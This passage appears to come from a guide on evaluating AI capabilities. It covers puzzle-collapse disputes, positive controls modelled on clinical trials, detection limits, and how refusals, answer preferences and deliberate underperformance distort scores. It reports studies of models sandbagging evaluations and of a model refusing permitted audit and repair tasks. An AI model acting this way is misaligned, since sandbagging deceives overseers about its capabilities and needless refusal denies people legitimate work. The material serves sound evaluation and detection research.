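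The formula fits other results better. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2 per cent of the puzzles with eight disks and collapsed at nine. Eight disks take 255 moves, so that rate implies the model gets about 99.3 per cent of moves right. At that accuracy, it should solve about 3 per cent of puzzles with nine disks, which take 511 moves, and there is about a 43 per cent chance that 25 attempts would all fail. The apparent collapse could therefore reflect a steady error rate and a small sample.

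Shojaee and colleagues offer two further arguments, but neither refutes the explanation that errors accumulate. One is that the first mistake comes early in the solution. But if a model makes one mistake per 100 moves, its first mistake will come at around move 100 on average, even when the puzzle takes 1,023 moves. Early mistakes are evidence against the output limit as the cause, but they are what accumulating errors would produce. The other argument is an experiment in which DeepSeek-R1 always chose the most probable next token rather than sampling randomly. It collapsed at eight disks instead of nine. This shows that random sampling wasn't the main problem, but a model can still make errors without it, because its most probable token may be wrong.

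Two of their other findings do count against a constant error rate. Claude sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10, although chance could account for some of this in a small sample. The short puzzles are better evidence. River Crossing with three pairs needs only 11 crossings. At 10 tokens per crossing, a model with a $p$ of 0.999 should solve it about 90 per cent of the time. Claude went wrong by about the fourth crossing, so it must have had trouble with the puzzle's rules rather than the length of the answer.

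### The river that nobody can cross

Lawsen's objection to River Crossing is correct. With a boat for three people, the puzzle can be solved for up to five pairs but not for six or more. The original study used a boat for three in all its larger puzzles, including those with six or more pairs, and counted every answer to the unsolvable ones as a failure, so a better model could not have scored higher on them. The researchers would have found the defect if they had tried to write a reference solution for each puzzle.

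Lawsen adds that models scored zero for recognising that these puzzles were impossible, but cites no replies in which a model did so. A model could also have scored zero by listing illegal crossings, and the score doesn't distinguish the two.

Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with six or more pairs from the revised version. They explain that a boat for four becomes optimal at that size and changes the structure of the puzzle, but this understates the problem, because the removed puzzles had no solution. They also reply that the models mostly collapsed at three pairs, where the puzzle is solvable. This supports the claim that the models failed at small sizes, but the scores for six or more pairs still provided no evidence.

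Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated River Crossing using only solvable puzzles, with ten runs for each combination of pairs and boat size. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with three pairs and a two-person boat, the puzzle that the models in the Apple study had failed. Both studies used nearly the same prompts, so the puzzle could be passed as set, and the earlier failure was due to the earlier models. Gemini did worst with five pairs and a three-person boat, the largest solvable puzzle for a boat of that size.

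It also reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. With four places, one pair can take another pair across, return together and fetch the next, which moves everyone in 197 crossings. Every actor stays with their own agent throughout, so the rule is never broken. This solution is long but requires almost no search. The puzzle with five pairs and a boat for three has a shorter solution, but it leaves very few safe moves. The success with 100 pairs therefore shows that the model can continue a simple pattern for a long time, but not that it would have solved the harder puzzles in the Apple study.

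### What remains of the collapse

These checks assign different causes to failures that had all appeared as the same zero:

| Puzzle | Most likely cause of failure |
|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, 13 or more disks | Output budget |
| Tower of Hanoi, about 8 to 10 disks | Limit of the model in carrying out long sequences of moves |
| River Crossing, 6 or more pairs, boat for three | Impossible task |
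| River Crossing, 3 pairs, boat for two | Limit of the models in the Apple study |
| River Crossing, 5 pairs, boat for three | Limit of Gemini 2.5 Pro in searching for a safe sequence |

The entry for eight to ten disks depends on which capability the evaluator has in mind. Lawsen asked several models for a short computer program that prints the solution for 15 disks. He reports very high accuracy in fewer than 5,000 tokens, but admits that he ran too few trials for a firm result. Using 15 disks adds no difficulty, since the same program works for three disks or 50. The test supports the claim that these models know the algorithm, perhaps from the many copies in their training data. It is not evidence that they can carry out the algorithm themselves for 255 moves, which is where Shojaee and colleagues saw them fail.

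Shojaee and colleagues defend the ban on programs by comparing it to a mathematics exam, where the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see the student's working. This defence is reasonable if the claim is about carrying out steps without tools. However, the results do not fully support their broader claim that the models may face fundamental barriers to reasoning that generalises. They acknowledge that four puzzles represent a narrow slice of reasoning, and Gemini's success with three pairs suggests that at least one of the barriers was specific to particular models.

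The models in this dispute all date from 2025 or earlier, so evaluators shouldn't apply the eight-disk threshold to models from 2026. An evaluator who repeats the test with a newer model should leave out the impossible crossings, set a budget at least twice as long as the list of moves, and record the position of the first wrong move. If the newer model fails at 11 disks, that position will show whether it made a mistake or stopped writing.

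## Positive controls: showing that the panel can register success

Suppose a company gives its new antidepressant to one group of patients and a placebo to another, and both groups improve equally. The drug may not work, or the trial may have been unable to show the effect of even an effective drug, for instance because patients skipped their pills or most would have recovered anyway. *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the US Food and Drug Administration's edition of an international guideline, defines assay sensitivity as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one.

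A trial demonstrates assay sensitivity, the ability to detect a drug that works, only if it finds a difference. This is a practical problem with antidepressants, because many good trials have shown that the standard drugs work, while others have found no advantage over placebo. The FDA therefore suggests adding a third group of patients, who take a drug already known to work. If the known drug beats placebo and the new one doesn't, the result is evidence against the new drug. If neither beats placebo, the trial provides no evidence about the new drug.

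The same reasoning applies to side effects. To show that a drug doesn't cause some harm, a trial should ordinarily include another drug that does cause it. This is the closest parallel to testing a model for a dangerous capability. Most mistakes in a trial make the treatments look alike, so a company trying to show that its drug works has a strong incentive to avoid them. The FDA warns that this incentive can be much weaker when the company wants to show that two treatments don't differ. A developer who hopes to report that a model can't do something dangerous may likewise have less reason to avoid mistakes.

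A panel that registered success in earlier models may still miss it in a new one. The FDA accepts past trials as evidence that a new trial can detect a drug's effect only if the new trial closely matches them in design and conduct. For a panel, that means using the same tasks, prompts, parser and budget. Even then, a new model may write its tool calls in a notation that the earlier models didn't use and the parser may not recognize.

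### How much a positive control changes the conclusion

In the example of the faulty programs, the evaluator can run a model already known to find such faults through the same five interfaces. Without this control, an undecided evaluator who allowed a 10 per cent chance of a fault shared by the interfaces ended with a 9.3 per cent probability that the target model was capable. The control's value depends on how much of that 10 per cent comes from faults that would stop every model, such as a missing library, rather than faults that affect only the target model. The figures below continue the invented example.

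| Result of the positive control | Chance of a fault for every model | Chance of a fault for the target model only | Probability that the target model is capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not run | 8% | 2% | 9.3% |
| Succeeds | 8% | 2% | 2.4% |
| Succeeds | 2% | 8% | 7.7% |
| Fails on all five interfaces | 8% | 2% | 49% |

In the last row, the evaluator ends up almost exactly at the initial 50 per cent, because a fault in the panel now explains both models' zeros. The third row shows that a successful control adds little if the likely faults are specific to the target model.

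The evaluator should also read the control's results separately for each interface. If the known model succeeds in free text but scores zero with tool calls, the target model's zero with tool calls is not evidence that it is incapable, and the evaluator should not count it.

### Another model, an easier task or a planted capability

For a positive control, the evaluator can use another model, give the target model an easier task that it is known to do, or train the capability into a copy of the target model.

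| Positive control | Faults it can expose | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Another model known to have the capability | Impossible tasks, a wrong answer key, a parser that fails for every model | A notation, template or refusal specific to the target model |
| An easier task that the target model can do | A notation or template that doesn't suit the target model | Defects in the harder tasks, limits that only long answers reach, refusals that only the harder tasks trigger |
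| A capability planted by training | Most faults in the tasks, the software or the grader | Demands that the training also taught the model to meet |

A positive control that uses a different model can fail to reveal a measurement flaw that affects the model being tested. In Wang and Sang's tests of tool calls, Qwen3 would have passed as a positive control because it writes its calls in the format that the Hermes parser expects, while Qwen2.5-Coder's calls still went undetected. For a new capability, there may also be no model known to have it.

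An easier task would have exposed that mismatch, because the target model would have failed it too. The forced-call check is a minimal version of this control. But an easier task may not reach the limit that stops the model on harder ones. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026), a method for checking whether a model has seen a benchmark's questions before, first allowed 320 tokens per answer to school mathematics problems. This limit cut off about 30 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers, and the model scored 71 per cent on the original questions. With 768 tokens and a parser that accepted one more answer format, it scored 93 per cent. The model would have passed an easy problem with a short answer under either limit.

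An easier task can also test a different ability from the one in question. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, found a similar limit when checking a statistical method on simulated decision makers whose parameters were known. The method recovered how closely their choices followed expected utility (the average value of an option's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities), but very little about the beliefs and preferences behind those choices. A successful check on the first quantity would have been misleading evidence that the method could recover the others.

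Planting the capability in a copy of the target model avoids many of these problems, because the control uses the same kind of model and the same tasks. It requires more resources and access to the model's weights. Training may also teach the copy to handle the interface, so it can succeed where a model that has the capability without this training would fail.

### One trained model and eight untrained ones

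Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, used a planted capability to test whether language models can tell when someone has altered their internal computation. While a model worked on an ordinary benchmark question, Ferrara changed its activity at one point in the network and then asked whether anything had changed. In sham runs, which serve as negative controls, Ferrara asked the same question without changing anything. A model that always answers yes is right about every altered run but wrong about every sham, so it gets no credit.

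Ferrara tested eight models from seven families, and none did better than chance. Ferrara's main measure is the probability that a model reports a change more strongly in an altered run than in a sham, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and the pooled result was 0.5007.

For the positive control, Ferrara trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 800 examples, half of them altered and half shams. The copy correctly identified 100 shams and 100 altered runs whose alterations had not appeared in its training. The questions and the scoring can therefore register this ability. A probe of the internal activity also detected the alterations in two untrained models, though such probes need controls of their own.

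The control leaves some explanations open for the other models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B writes out long reasoning that can exceed its 512-token limit, so its score may reflect unfinished reasoning instead of an answer. A trained Qwen model's success doesn't rule this out. The pooled figure comes from only two models, each tested on 32 items per benchmark, whereas the comparison of all eight models used two items per benchmark.

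Even for Qwen, the result depends on which answer the evaluator records. The untrained model gave the same yes-or-no answer on every trial Ferrara could score, so that answer scored exactly 0.5. But its stated confidence was lower after an alteration and distinguished altered runs from shams with a score of 0.647. Ferrara concludes that the information exists inside the models but doesn't reach their self-reports. The trained copy fits this explanation, since its training taught it to make this report.

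Ferrara also asked models to reflect, without telling them that anything might have changed, to see whether they would volunteer that something was wrong. This part of the study produced no complete pair of altered and sham runs, so Ferrara gives no estimate for it. Reporting a zero would have treated missing data as evidence of incapability.

### A panel that almost nothing passes

A positive control matters most when nearly everything fails. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Auditing Discovery Claims*, a separate study from SameFact, with computer programs that design RNA. RNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit that folds back on itself as units pair up. The programs had to find sequences that fold into given shapes with crossing pairs, called pseudoknots. Chen and colleagues used three other programs, pKiss, ProbKnot and ShapeKnots, to predict how the sequences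 would fold, and did not make the molecules.

The first design program used pKiss to improve its candidates, and pKiss accepted its designs for 43 of 60 targets. ProbKnot accepted only two of those 43, and all three predictors accepted just one. DesiRNA is an existing program that doesn't optimise for pKiss. pKiss also accepted its designs for the same 43 targets, and ProbKnot accepted 26 of them. This suggests that the first program mostly exploited pKiss's errors, although the two programs also differ in other ways.

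But the three predictors didn't unanimously accept any of DesiRNA's designs either. Chen and colleagues point out that an audit nothing can pass gives the same table as an audit that can't detect anything. On 80 natural RNAs with known pseudoknots, pKiss recovered the crossing pairs in 20 per cent of cases, ShapeKnots in 11 per cent and ProbKnot in 4 per cent. All three succeeded on the same RNA in only about 1 per cent of cases. If correct designs fared no better than natural RNAs, 60 of them would produce less than one unanimous acceptance on average. The score of 1 out of 60 therefore shows that the claim of 43 successes depended on one predictor, but it doesn't show that the other designs would fail to fold.

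Chen and colleagues therefore looked for designs that could pass. They had six frontier models write their own design programs and tested in depth the two that ran without timing out. These programs and a second program by the researchers had to produce designs that satisfied pKiss and ProbKnot, and none of them could use ShapeKnots. In 951 comparisons where both sides had satisfied the first two predictors on the same target, ShapeKnots accepted 29.3 per cent of the designs from the model-written programs and 9.5 per cent of those from the researchers' program. The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from 10.8 to 29.7 percentage points. The model-written programs ran pKiss far less often, so a longer search doesn't explain their advantage.

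ShapeKnots can therefore accept designs and distinguish between programs, which the earlier table didn't show. This is weaker evidence than a test on a design already known to fold correctly, because nobody knows whether the accepted designs do. The result also covers only two of the six programs.

Adding more predictors doesn't fully solve the problem, because they can share errors. These programs estimate how stable a fold is from measured energies, which depend on each base pair and its neighbours. If two predictors use the same energy values and one value is wrong, both will be wrong about the same designs, so the second prediction adds little evidence. The paper's abstract describes all three predictors as using the same energy parameters, but a later passage lists ShapeKnots as an exception.

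Chen and colleagues also measured agreement between the predictors on the natural RNAs using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Correcting for chance matters here because two predictors that reject almost everything will usually agree. Kappa was 0.67 for pKiss and ShapeKnots. The values involving ProbKnot were lower but very uncertain, because it recovered only three of the 80 natural pseudoknots. A unanimous result from these three predictors is therefore weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

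### The smallest effect a test can find

Ferrara's trained model answered every question correctly, which shows that the test can register a strong ability but not that it would register a weak one. To judge how weak an ability the test could register, the evaluator needs the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true effect that a test of a given size would find with a stated probability, usually 80 per cent.

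With the same 100 faulty programs, the smallest ability a test can reliably detect can vary widely between interfaces. In free text, where a guess almost never succeeds, a model that solves 1.6 per cent of such programs has an 80 per cent chance of at least one success. With four answer options, the evaluator has to require at least 33 right answers to keep the chance of passing by guessing alone below 5 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of reaching 33, a model has to be able to solve about 15 per cent of the programs and guess on the rest. If it can solve only 10 per cent, the test will miss that ability about half the time.

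CleanScore shows how insensitive a carefully planned test can be. Opoku and Banahene compare a model's accuracy on a benchmark's public questions with its accuracy on reworded versions, since a model that has memorised the public wording should do better on the originals. They checked five models on two benchmarks and found no advantage that met their rule for claiming one. But they also calculated that the rule would detect a real advantage of ten percentage points in only 5 to 11 per cent of audits. If an evaluator initially thinks a ten-point advantage and no advantage are equally likely, a negative result lowers the probability of the ten-point advantage only from 50 per cent to between 47 and 49, even if the rule never raises a false alarm.

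The rule is insensitive mainly because of its negative control. Rewording can make a question harder even for a model that has never seen the original, so Opoku and Banahene wrote new questions, reworded them in the same way, and used the results to correct for this. They had only 40 or 60 control questions per benchmark, which made the correction so uncertain that the corrected 95 per cent intervals were 23 to 44 points wide. A measured advantage of ten points would be compatible with no real advantage. They estimate that 200 control questions would roughly halve the width of the intervals.

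For Phi-3-mini on school mathematics, the interval without this correction excludes advantages above about five points. Reporting that interval tells readers more than reporting only that the test found nothing.

Planting an effect also revealed a loss that a sample-size calculation would not show. Opoku and Banahene trained four models on the public wording of 100 questions. The models' accuracy rose by 25 points on that wording and by 19 points on reworded versions they had never seen. An audit that compares the two wordings measures only the six-point difference. Adding more questions would make that measurement more precise but wouldn't recover the other 19 points.

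An evaluator can look for such limits by planting a capability at several strengths, for example by training copies of the target model for different lengths of time. If the panel detects the capability only in the strongest copies, a score of zero is only weak evidence against weaker versions of it.

### When the control itself fails

A positive control can fail even though the panel works. In another experiment, Opoku and Banahene trained two small models on public benchmark questions to test whether the audit could detect the training. The effect was clear in SmolLM2-360M, where training raised the advantage of the public wording by 2.0 points. The estimated effect on Qwen2.5-0.5B was larger, at 4.3 points, but its results varied about four times as much between training runs, so ten runs were too few to distinguish the effect from zero. An evaluator who gets such a result should repeat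 the control before concluding that the panel is flawed.

Sometimes the intended change never reaches the model. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, examined how tests of safety benchmarks can go wrong. Such a test edits the questions and checks whether the scores change when they should, and only then. One of their edits relabelled the answer options but wrote the new labels to a data field that the scoring program didn't read, so on two benchmarks the prompt stayed identical in every case. The unchanged scores would have looked like evidence that relabelling doesn't affect the models. A check of the older prompt-building program had found almost no such failures, because that program did read the new labels.

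While repairing this fault, Li and colleagues introduced another. The new scoring program retrieved the probabilities of only the model's most likely words. When the answer words weren't among them, the program couldn't compare the answers, and the measured effects of the edits to format and wording fell to exactly zero. Li and colleagues found the error by inspecting the probabilities after a rerun. Their effect measure also counts the size of a change but ignores its direction. An edit that should make a model choose the opposite answer could push it further towards the original one and still count as a large effect.

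An evaluator can avoid some of these mistakes by checking that the control made the intended change before looking at the final score. Chen and colleagues did this when they tried to explain why the model-written programs produced better RNA designs. They suspected that the difference came from stretches of sequence that could pair with the wrong part of the chain. Their first attempt to reduce these stretches left the average number per design at 0.076, so they discarded the test because it couldn't count against their explanation. A second attempt lowered the average to 0.045, but ShapeKnots still accepted no more of the designs, which is evidence against the explanation.

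Negative controls can't replace positive ones. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) illustrates this with tests of simplified descriptions of physical systems. A good simplification should predict its own future, but one that represents every state as zero does this perfectly and contains no information. This empty description met the requirement on 124 of 129 chaotic systems. A stricter test also required the simplification to preserve quantities chosen in advance. On a separate set of constructed systems, the stricter test rejected all 72 worthless descriptions and accepted all 24 genuine ones. A test that rejected everything would also have rejected the 72, so only the 24 acceptances show that the stricter test can detect a good description.

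Ideal controls can overstate how well a test will work in practice. When a search program had to estimate the 24 genuine descriptions from data, the same test accepted only 17. The other seven may have been poor estimates that the test correctly rejected, or usable estimates that failed because the test was too strict. Positive controls should therefore include imperfect answers like those a real model would give, as well as a perfect reference solution.

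### A null result without a positive control

In *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?*, Panossian (2026) tested whether two language models write more similar programs when a psychological theory is written as explicit instructions instead of connected prose. Panossian fixed the hypotheses and analysis in advance, assigned the formats at random, and collected all 320 planned programs in each of two stages. One main measure was whether a program resembled the other model's program for the same theory more than that model's programs for different theories. The scores were between 0.469 and 0.523, about chance level, while the plan required 0.80.

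The controls Panossian lists for the main measures are negative ones, such as deliberately breaking the alignment between programs. These guard against finding similarity where there is none, but they can't show that a measure would register a match between two programs that express the same theory. Unless the measure is also tested on such a pair, a score at chance could mean that the format made no difference, that the models wrote unrelated programs in either format, or that the measure couldn't detect the resemblance.

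On a second measure, the distance between programs, the instruction format appeared to bring the two models' programs closer together in one stage. One of the two planned analyses found an effect that survived correction for multiple tests, but the other found a much smaller effect, below the required size. If the effect is real, the experiment could detect at least some changes in similarity. A clinical trial that finds a difference provides the same kind of internal evidence. However, this evidence concerns only the distance between programs and doesn't show that the matching score works.

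The results support the conclusion that the instruction format didn't produce the improvement Panossian had predicted, but not the broader claim that format has no effect on how similarly models translate a theory. To test that claim, a researcher could write pairs of programs that express the same theory with small differences, mix them with programs for other theories, and check whether the matching score exceeds 0.80. If it did, the scores near 0.5 would be much stronger evidence that the models' programs didn't match.

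## Models that can do the task but do not

A target model that refuses a task, prefers a different kind of answer or deliberately does badly can fail on every interface even though a positive control passes them all. It fails on all of them because they present the same task. A model trained to refuse to look for security holes will probably refuse whether the evaluator asks it to choose from four line numbers, type an answer in a text box or edit the program with a tool.

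The log-probability interface can show the same failure as the others, because training that makes a model give a different answer makes that answer more probable.

### Refusals counted as failures

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tests how well 25 models respond to people in a suicide or self-harm crisis. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote 718 conversations, along with weighted criteria for a good reply, such as recognising the distress or naming a suitable crisis service. A model's score is the share of the weight that its replies earn.

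Claude Fable 5 returned an empty final reply in 162 of 2,154 attempts. On 46 conversations it did so in all three runs, so an evaluator who tested only those would have recorded only zeros. Claude Sonnet 5, reached by the same route with the same settings, answered every affected conversation. The empty replies carried a content-filter flag and arrived in about 3 seconds, compared with 17 for real answers, so a time-out is unlikely. Rein and colleagues couldn't determine whether the filter belonged to the model's provider or to the service that relayed their requests.

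These silences changed which of two versions of the model scored higher. When they are counted as zeros, Fable 5.1 scored 71.6 per cent and Fable 5 scored 69.4. On the 668 conversations that both versions answered, Fable 5.1 scored 72.6 per cent and Fable 5 scored 74.9. Zero is a fair score for the deployed system, because silence is a failure for a person in crisis, but it is a poor measure of how well the model can reply.

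A model can also refuse by giving a sound argument. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained small neural networks to predict deaths among simulated patients with a brain haemorrhage. They planted a relationship in some of the networks, such as a risk that rises once a laboratory value passes a threshold. They then gave GPT-6 Astra the weights as text and set it three tasks: describing what the network computes (reading), finding a group of patients whose risk the network predicted wrongly (auditing), and correcting the network by editing the weights (repair).

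With the one-line instruction "Answer the user's request", the model declined 17 of 21 audit and repair runs. Its responses included the objection that a group's risk can't be called distorted without a reference to compare it with. This is true, but the model could have chosen a reasonable reference. Liu and Yang then left the prompts unchanged and added an explicit instruction to choose the most defensible option, name it and continue, and the model declined none of 24 runs.

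| Result without refusals or false answers | Default instruction | Explicit instruction | With a calculation tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the misjudged group | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 6 of 6 |
| Recovered the planted relationship in a network of 3,457 weights | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 12 of 12 |

Under the default instruction, all three failures in the first row were refusals, and the explicit instruction turned two of them into successes. It did not change the overall count in the second row, where the obstacle was different. In its failed readings, the model wrote that it couldn't carry out the calculations it had planned, so it approximated the network around one typical patient. A calculation tool removed that obstacle, though the result then describes the model together with the tool. There were few runs, but they show why Liu and Yang recommend counting refusals separately from wrong answers.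 The two need different remedies, and a single failure rate would not distinguish them.

A model that stops refusing may still not give a useful answer. In one repair task, the model had to raise the predicted risk of one group of patients by an exact amount and leave all other patients' risk unchanged. It refused all three times under the default instruction. Under the explicit instruction, it raised every patient's risk by half that amount, which minimises the largest error for any patient but isn't what the task required.

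An instruction that discourages refusal might also lead a model to invent findings, so Liu and Yang ran the audit on an unbiased network as a negative control. With the explicit instruction alone, the model raised no false alarms in three control runs. When the prompt also specified a reference for comparison, the model raised a false alarm in all three. It still found the misjudged group in two of three runs with that prompt, so the two prompts would have looked equally good without the control.

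### Preferring a different answer

A model can also leave something out without refusing a request. Shigemura (2026), in *Learned but Not Expressed*, collected 300 stories and pieces of advice from three models and found none in which a problem was solved by divine intervention, unexplained coincidence or similar means. When asked directly for examples of such solutions, the same models supplied them in 80 to 87 per cent of requests.

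The upper bound of about 1 per cent from the 300 failures therefore applies only to the ordinary prompts. The study is small, and Shigemura labelled all the outputs alone and added the direct requests afterwards. Listing examples is also easier than building a story around one.

DistressBench has a similar pattern. On criteria that call for a safety disclaimer, 22 of the 25 models earned only 5 to 11 per cent of the weight, while one earned 84.6 per cent. The criteria can therefore be met, but one model's success doesn't show that the other 22 could meet them. Rein and colleagues investigated this by testing the models on their own failures:

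1. They took a criterion that a model's reply had failed and a clinician's reply had met.
2. They showed the model both replies in random order, without the criterion, and asked which was the better message to send.
3. They showed the same pair with the criterion and asked which reply satisfied it.

The table covers 3,687 failed criteria from 21 models. It leaves out one model that often couldn't tell a deliberately weak reply from a clinician's.

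| Without the criterion | With the criterion | Share of the lost weight |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the clinician's reply and names what its own lacked | Picks the right reply | 7.1% |
| Prefers the clinician's reply but doesn't name what was missing | Picks the right reply | 3.9% |
| Doesn't prefer the clinician's reply | Picks the right reply | 85.0% |
| Doesn't prefer the clinician's reply | Can't pick the right reply | 4.1% |

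For 85.0 per cent of the lost weight, the model could apply the criterion when given it, but otherwise did not judge the reply that met it to be better. On criteria about directing people to practical help, models argued in 39.4 per cent of their explanations that leaving the item out was right. The experiment can't settle whether the models or the clinicians have the better judgment, which is a clinical question.

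The 4.1 per cent may be too low. A model that can't tell the replies apart and guesses would be right about half the time, and its correct guesses would count towards the 85.0 per cent. If all such models guessed, the true share would be about 8 per cent.

The 85.0 per cent also depends on which reply the model compared with its own. When Rein and colleagues replaced the clinician's reply with one from another model that met the same criterion, the model preferred the alternative in 34.0 per cent of cases, up from 10.4 per cent. Some of its original preference for its own reply was therefore due to the clinician's writing style rather than the missing item.

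Even a correct choice between two replies doesn't prove that the model could have written the better one. Many people can recognise a good translation that they could not have produced. Choosing only requires checking two finished texts against one criterion, whereas writing requires producing the right content and fitting it into a suitable message.

Rein and colleagues tested this step in 300 conversations where the model had preferred the clinician's reply and named what its own reply lacked. They gave the model its own explanation and asked it to write a new reply. The new reply met the failed criterion only 53.2 per cent of the time, even though these were favourable cases from the table's first row. The experiment has no such result for the 85.0 per cent, so that figure measures recognition without preference, not the share of failures that the models could have avoided. A more direct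 test would give the model the criterion itself and ask for a reply that meets it.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model is sandbagging when it deliberately does worse than it can. Counting refusals won't reveal this, because the model gives wrong answers that may look like ordinary mistakes.

One way to look for sandbagging is to keep the questions the same and change what the model believes about the consequences of a high score. *Propensities Please* (2026) does this with ordinary data-analysis questions. In one condition, the model just answers them. In the other, each question carries a note saying that the task stands in for a dangerous capability and that evaluators will treat a high score as a warning sign. With the note, the model sandbagged on 43 per cent of questions. The rate rose to 96 per cent after the researchers trained the model on documents that presented the evaluation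 as consequential. This training deliberately gave the model a reason to underperform, so the 96 per cent figure isn't an estimate for models in general.

If a model does well on the plain questions and badly on the same questions with the note, it has the capability. If it does badly with and without the note, it may be incapable, or it may be underperforming in both cases.

### Training on a few examples

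Further training can test for a hidden capability even when the evaluator does not know why the model fails. The evaluator trains the model on a few correct solutions and then gives it new tasks. A few examples contain too little information to teach a complex skill from scratch, so a large improvement suggests that the model already had most of that skill.

To check whether an elicitation method works, researchers need models that certainly have a hidden capability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues made such models by training them to do a task well only when the prompt contained a password. They then tried to recover that performance without the password. The score with the password measures how much there is to recover.

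On tasks that call for a long answer, such as writing a program, training on a single good solution often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions on general knowledge required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter carries much less information than a program. Examples from one subject usually restored performance in others too. The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. A model trained on examples from a weaker model outperformed the weaker one but often stayed far below its own hidden level. This is a serious limitation if a model's hidden ability exceeds that of anyone who could write the examples.

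Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested the method on two models whose underperformance was harder to detect. Training on one correct solution to a task restored both models' full performance on it. Training on a different task worked for the model that underperformed broadly but failed for the one that underperformed on a single task.

Later results are less encouraging. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compares several methods for eliciting a suppressed ability in Mistral models, and the table gives accuracy after two of them. "Password-locked" models need a password to perform well. In "circuit-broken" models, the ability was suppressed by changing their internal activity.

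| Model | Five worked examples in the prompt | Further training (average of five trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Password-locked, base | 57.8% | 39.2% |
| Password-locked, instruction-trained | 51.4% | 21.5% |
| Circuit-broken, base | 26.8% | 55.2% |
| Circuit-broken, instruction-trained | 28.1% | 34.0% |

Putting examples in the prompt recovered much more ability than training did on the password-locked models, but training did better on the circuit-broken ones. An evaluator who tried only one of these methods could have missed most of the ability in at least one model. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) also found in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that a hidden ability can persist through some further training, so failing a test after training does not prove that a model is incapable.

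Researchers can measure how much hidden performance a method recovers only if they know the model's hidden score. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) defines recovery as a share of the gap between a model's suppressed score and its score with the password, and measures it on questions held out from the procedure. The paper reports that adjusting the model's internal activity worked as well as fine-tuning. But the method relies on about 40 paired recordings of the model's honest and underperforming behaviour, and an evaluator who doesn't know how to obtain honest behaviour wouldn't have these.

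### Whether training reveals an ability or teaches it

A successful training test has the opposite weakness, because the training may have taught the model the ability instead of revealing it. Taylor and colleagues found signs of this in their results. Training on one example also raised the scores of two models that were hiding nothing, by about 10 percentage points each on one set of questions. On tic-tac-toe, most models' scores rose to nearly 100 per cent, but the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every game by copying the moves in the example.

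Training can also raise a model's score by more than the model was hiding. In the model that underperformed on a single task, a set of computer-security puzzles, the password raised the score by 13 points, but training on one solution raised it by about 35. At least 22 of those points came from something other than ending the deliberate underperformance. Taylor and colleagues also kept the stage of each model's training that scored highest on the evaluation, which inflates the gains somewhat because the highest of several scores is partly luck.

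Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much a model learned from its training examples. Before the model trains on each example, they record how surprised it is by the right answer. If it gave that answer a probability $p$, the surprise is $-\log_2 p$ bits. They then subtract the average surprise of the finished model on new examples and add up the differences:

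$$\text{EDL} \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\,\ell_i - L_{\text{test}}\,\right]$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the surprise at example *i* before training on it, $L_{\text{test}}$ is the finished model's average surprise on new examples, and $n$ is the number of training examples.

Suppose two hypothetical models are trained on four-option questions about finding faults in programs. Both start at chance, where the loss on each question is 2 bits, and end by giving the right answer a probability of 0.9, where the loss is 0.15 bits. The first model reaches that level after three examples and has absorbed about 5.5 bits. The second improves steadily over 2,000 examples and has absorbed about 1,850 bits. The two models have matching scores both before and after training, but the first almost certainly had the ability already, since three answer letters contain too little information to teach it.

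A small number of bits doesn't always mean that the model already had the ability. The winning moves in tic-tac-toe take few bits to describe, and a model can learn them from one game. Donoway and colleagues also show that a model may improve quickly at first just because it is learning the answer format. In that case, training has removed an auxiliary demand, and the improvement isn't evidence for or against deliberate underperformance.

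An evaluator can make teaching a less likely explanation in three ways. The first is to use very few examples, which limits what the model can learn. The second is to test on held-out tasks that the examples don't help to solve. Varying the opponent's play, for instance, would have exposed the copied tic-tac-toe moves. The third is to use the same examples to train a comparison model that never had the ability, which shows how much the examples can teach. If the target model gains 40 points on new tasks and the comparison model gains 2, the target probably already had the ability. If both gain 40, the result is not evidence that the target had it.

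Testing on held-out tasks isn't enough to identify a hidden ability without a comparison model that performs openly. In the study by Taylor and colleagues, training such a model on one programming solution raised its score on a set of reasoning questions by 10 points, as much as training it on those questions directly. An evaluator who saw only that gain might have suspected that the model had been hiding an ability.

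The comparison model must also learn as readily as the target. A much smaller model may learn nothing from an example that would teach a larger one, which would make it look as if the target had the ability all along. The best choice is a model of the same size and design whose training left out the relevant material, but one rarely exists for a broad skill like programming.

The distinction between revealing an ability and teaching it matters more when people can't train the model. If the weights are public and training on one example is enough to produce a dangerous ability, anyone can produce it either way. If people can only send prompts, they can't use an ability the model would first have to be taught, but they may find a prompt that brings out a hidden one.

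## Internal readings and stronger harnesses: capability revealed or supplied

An evaluator can also look for a hidden ability without training the target model, either by reading the model's internal activity or by putting it in a better harness. Both methods can reveal an ability that the original interfaces missed. But a program that reads the activity may learn to do the task itself, and a better harness may do part of the task for the model.

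### How to train a probe

For the faulty programs, an evaluator could build the panel's internal probe like this:

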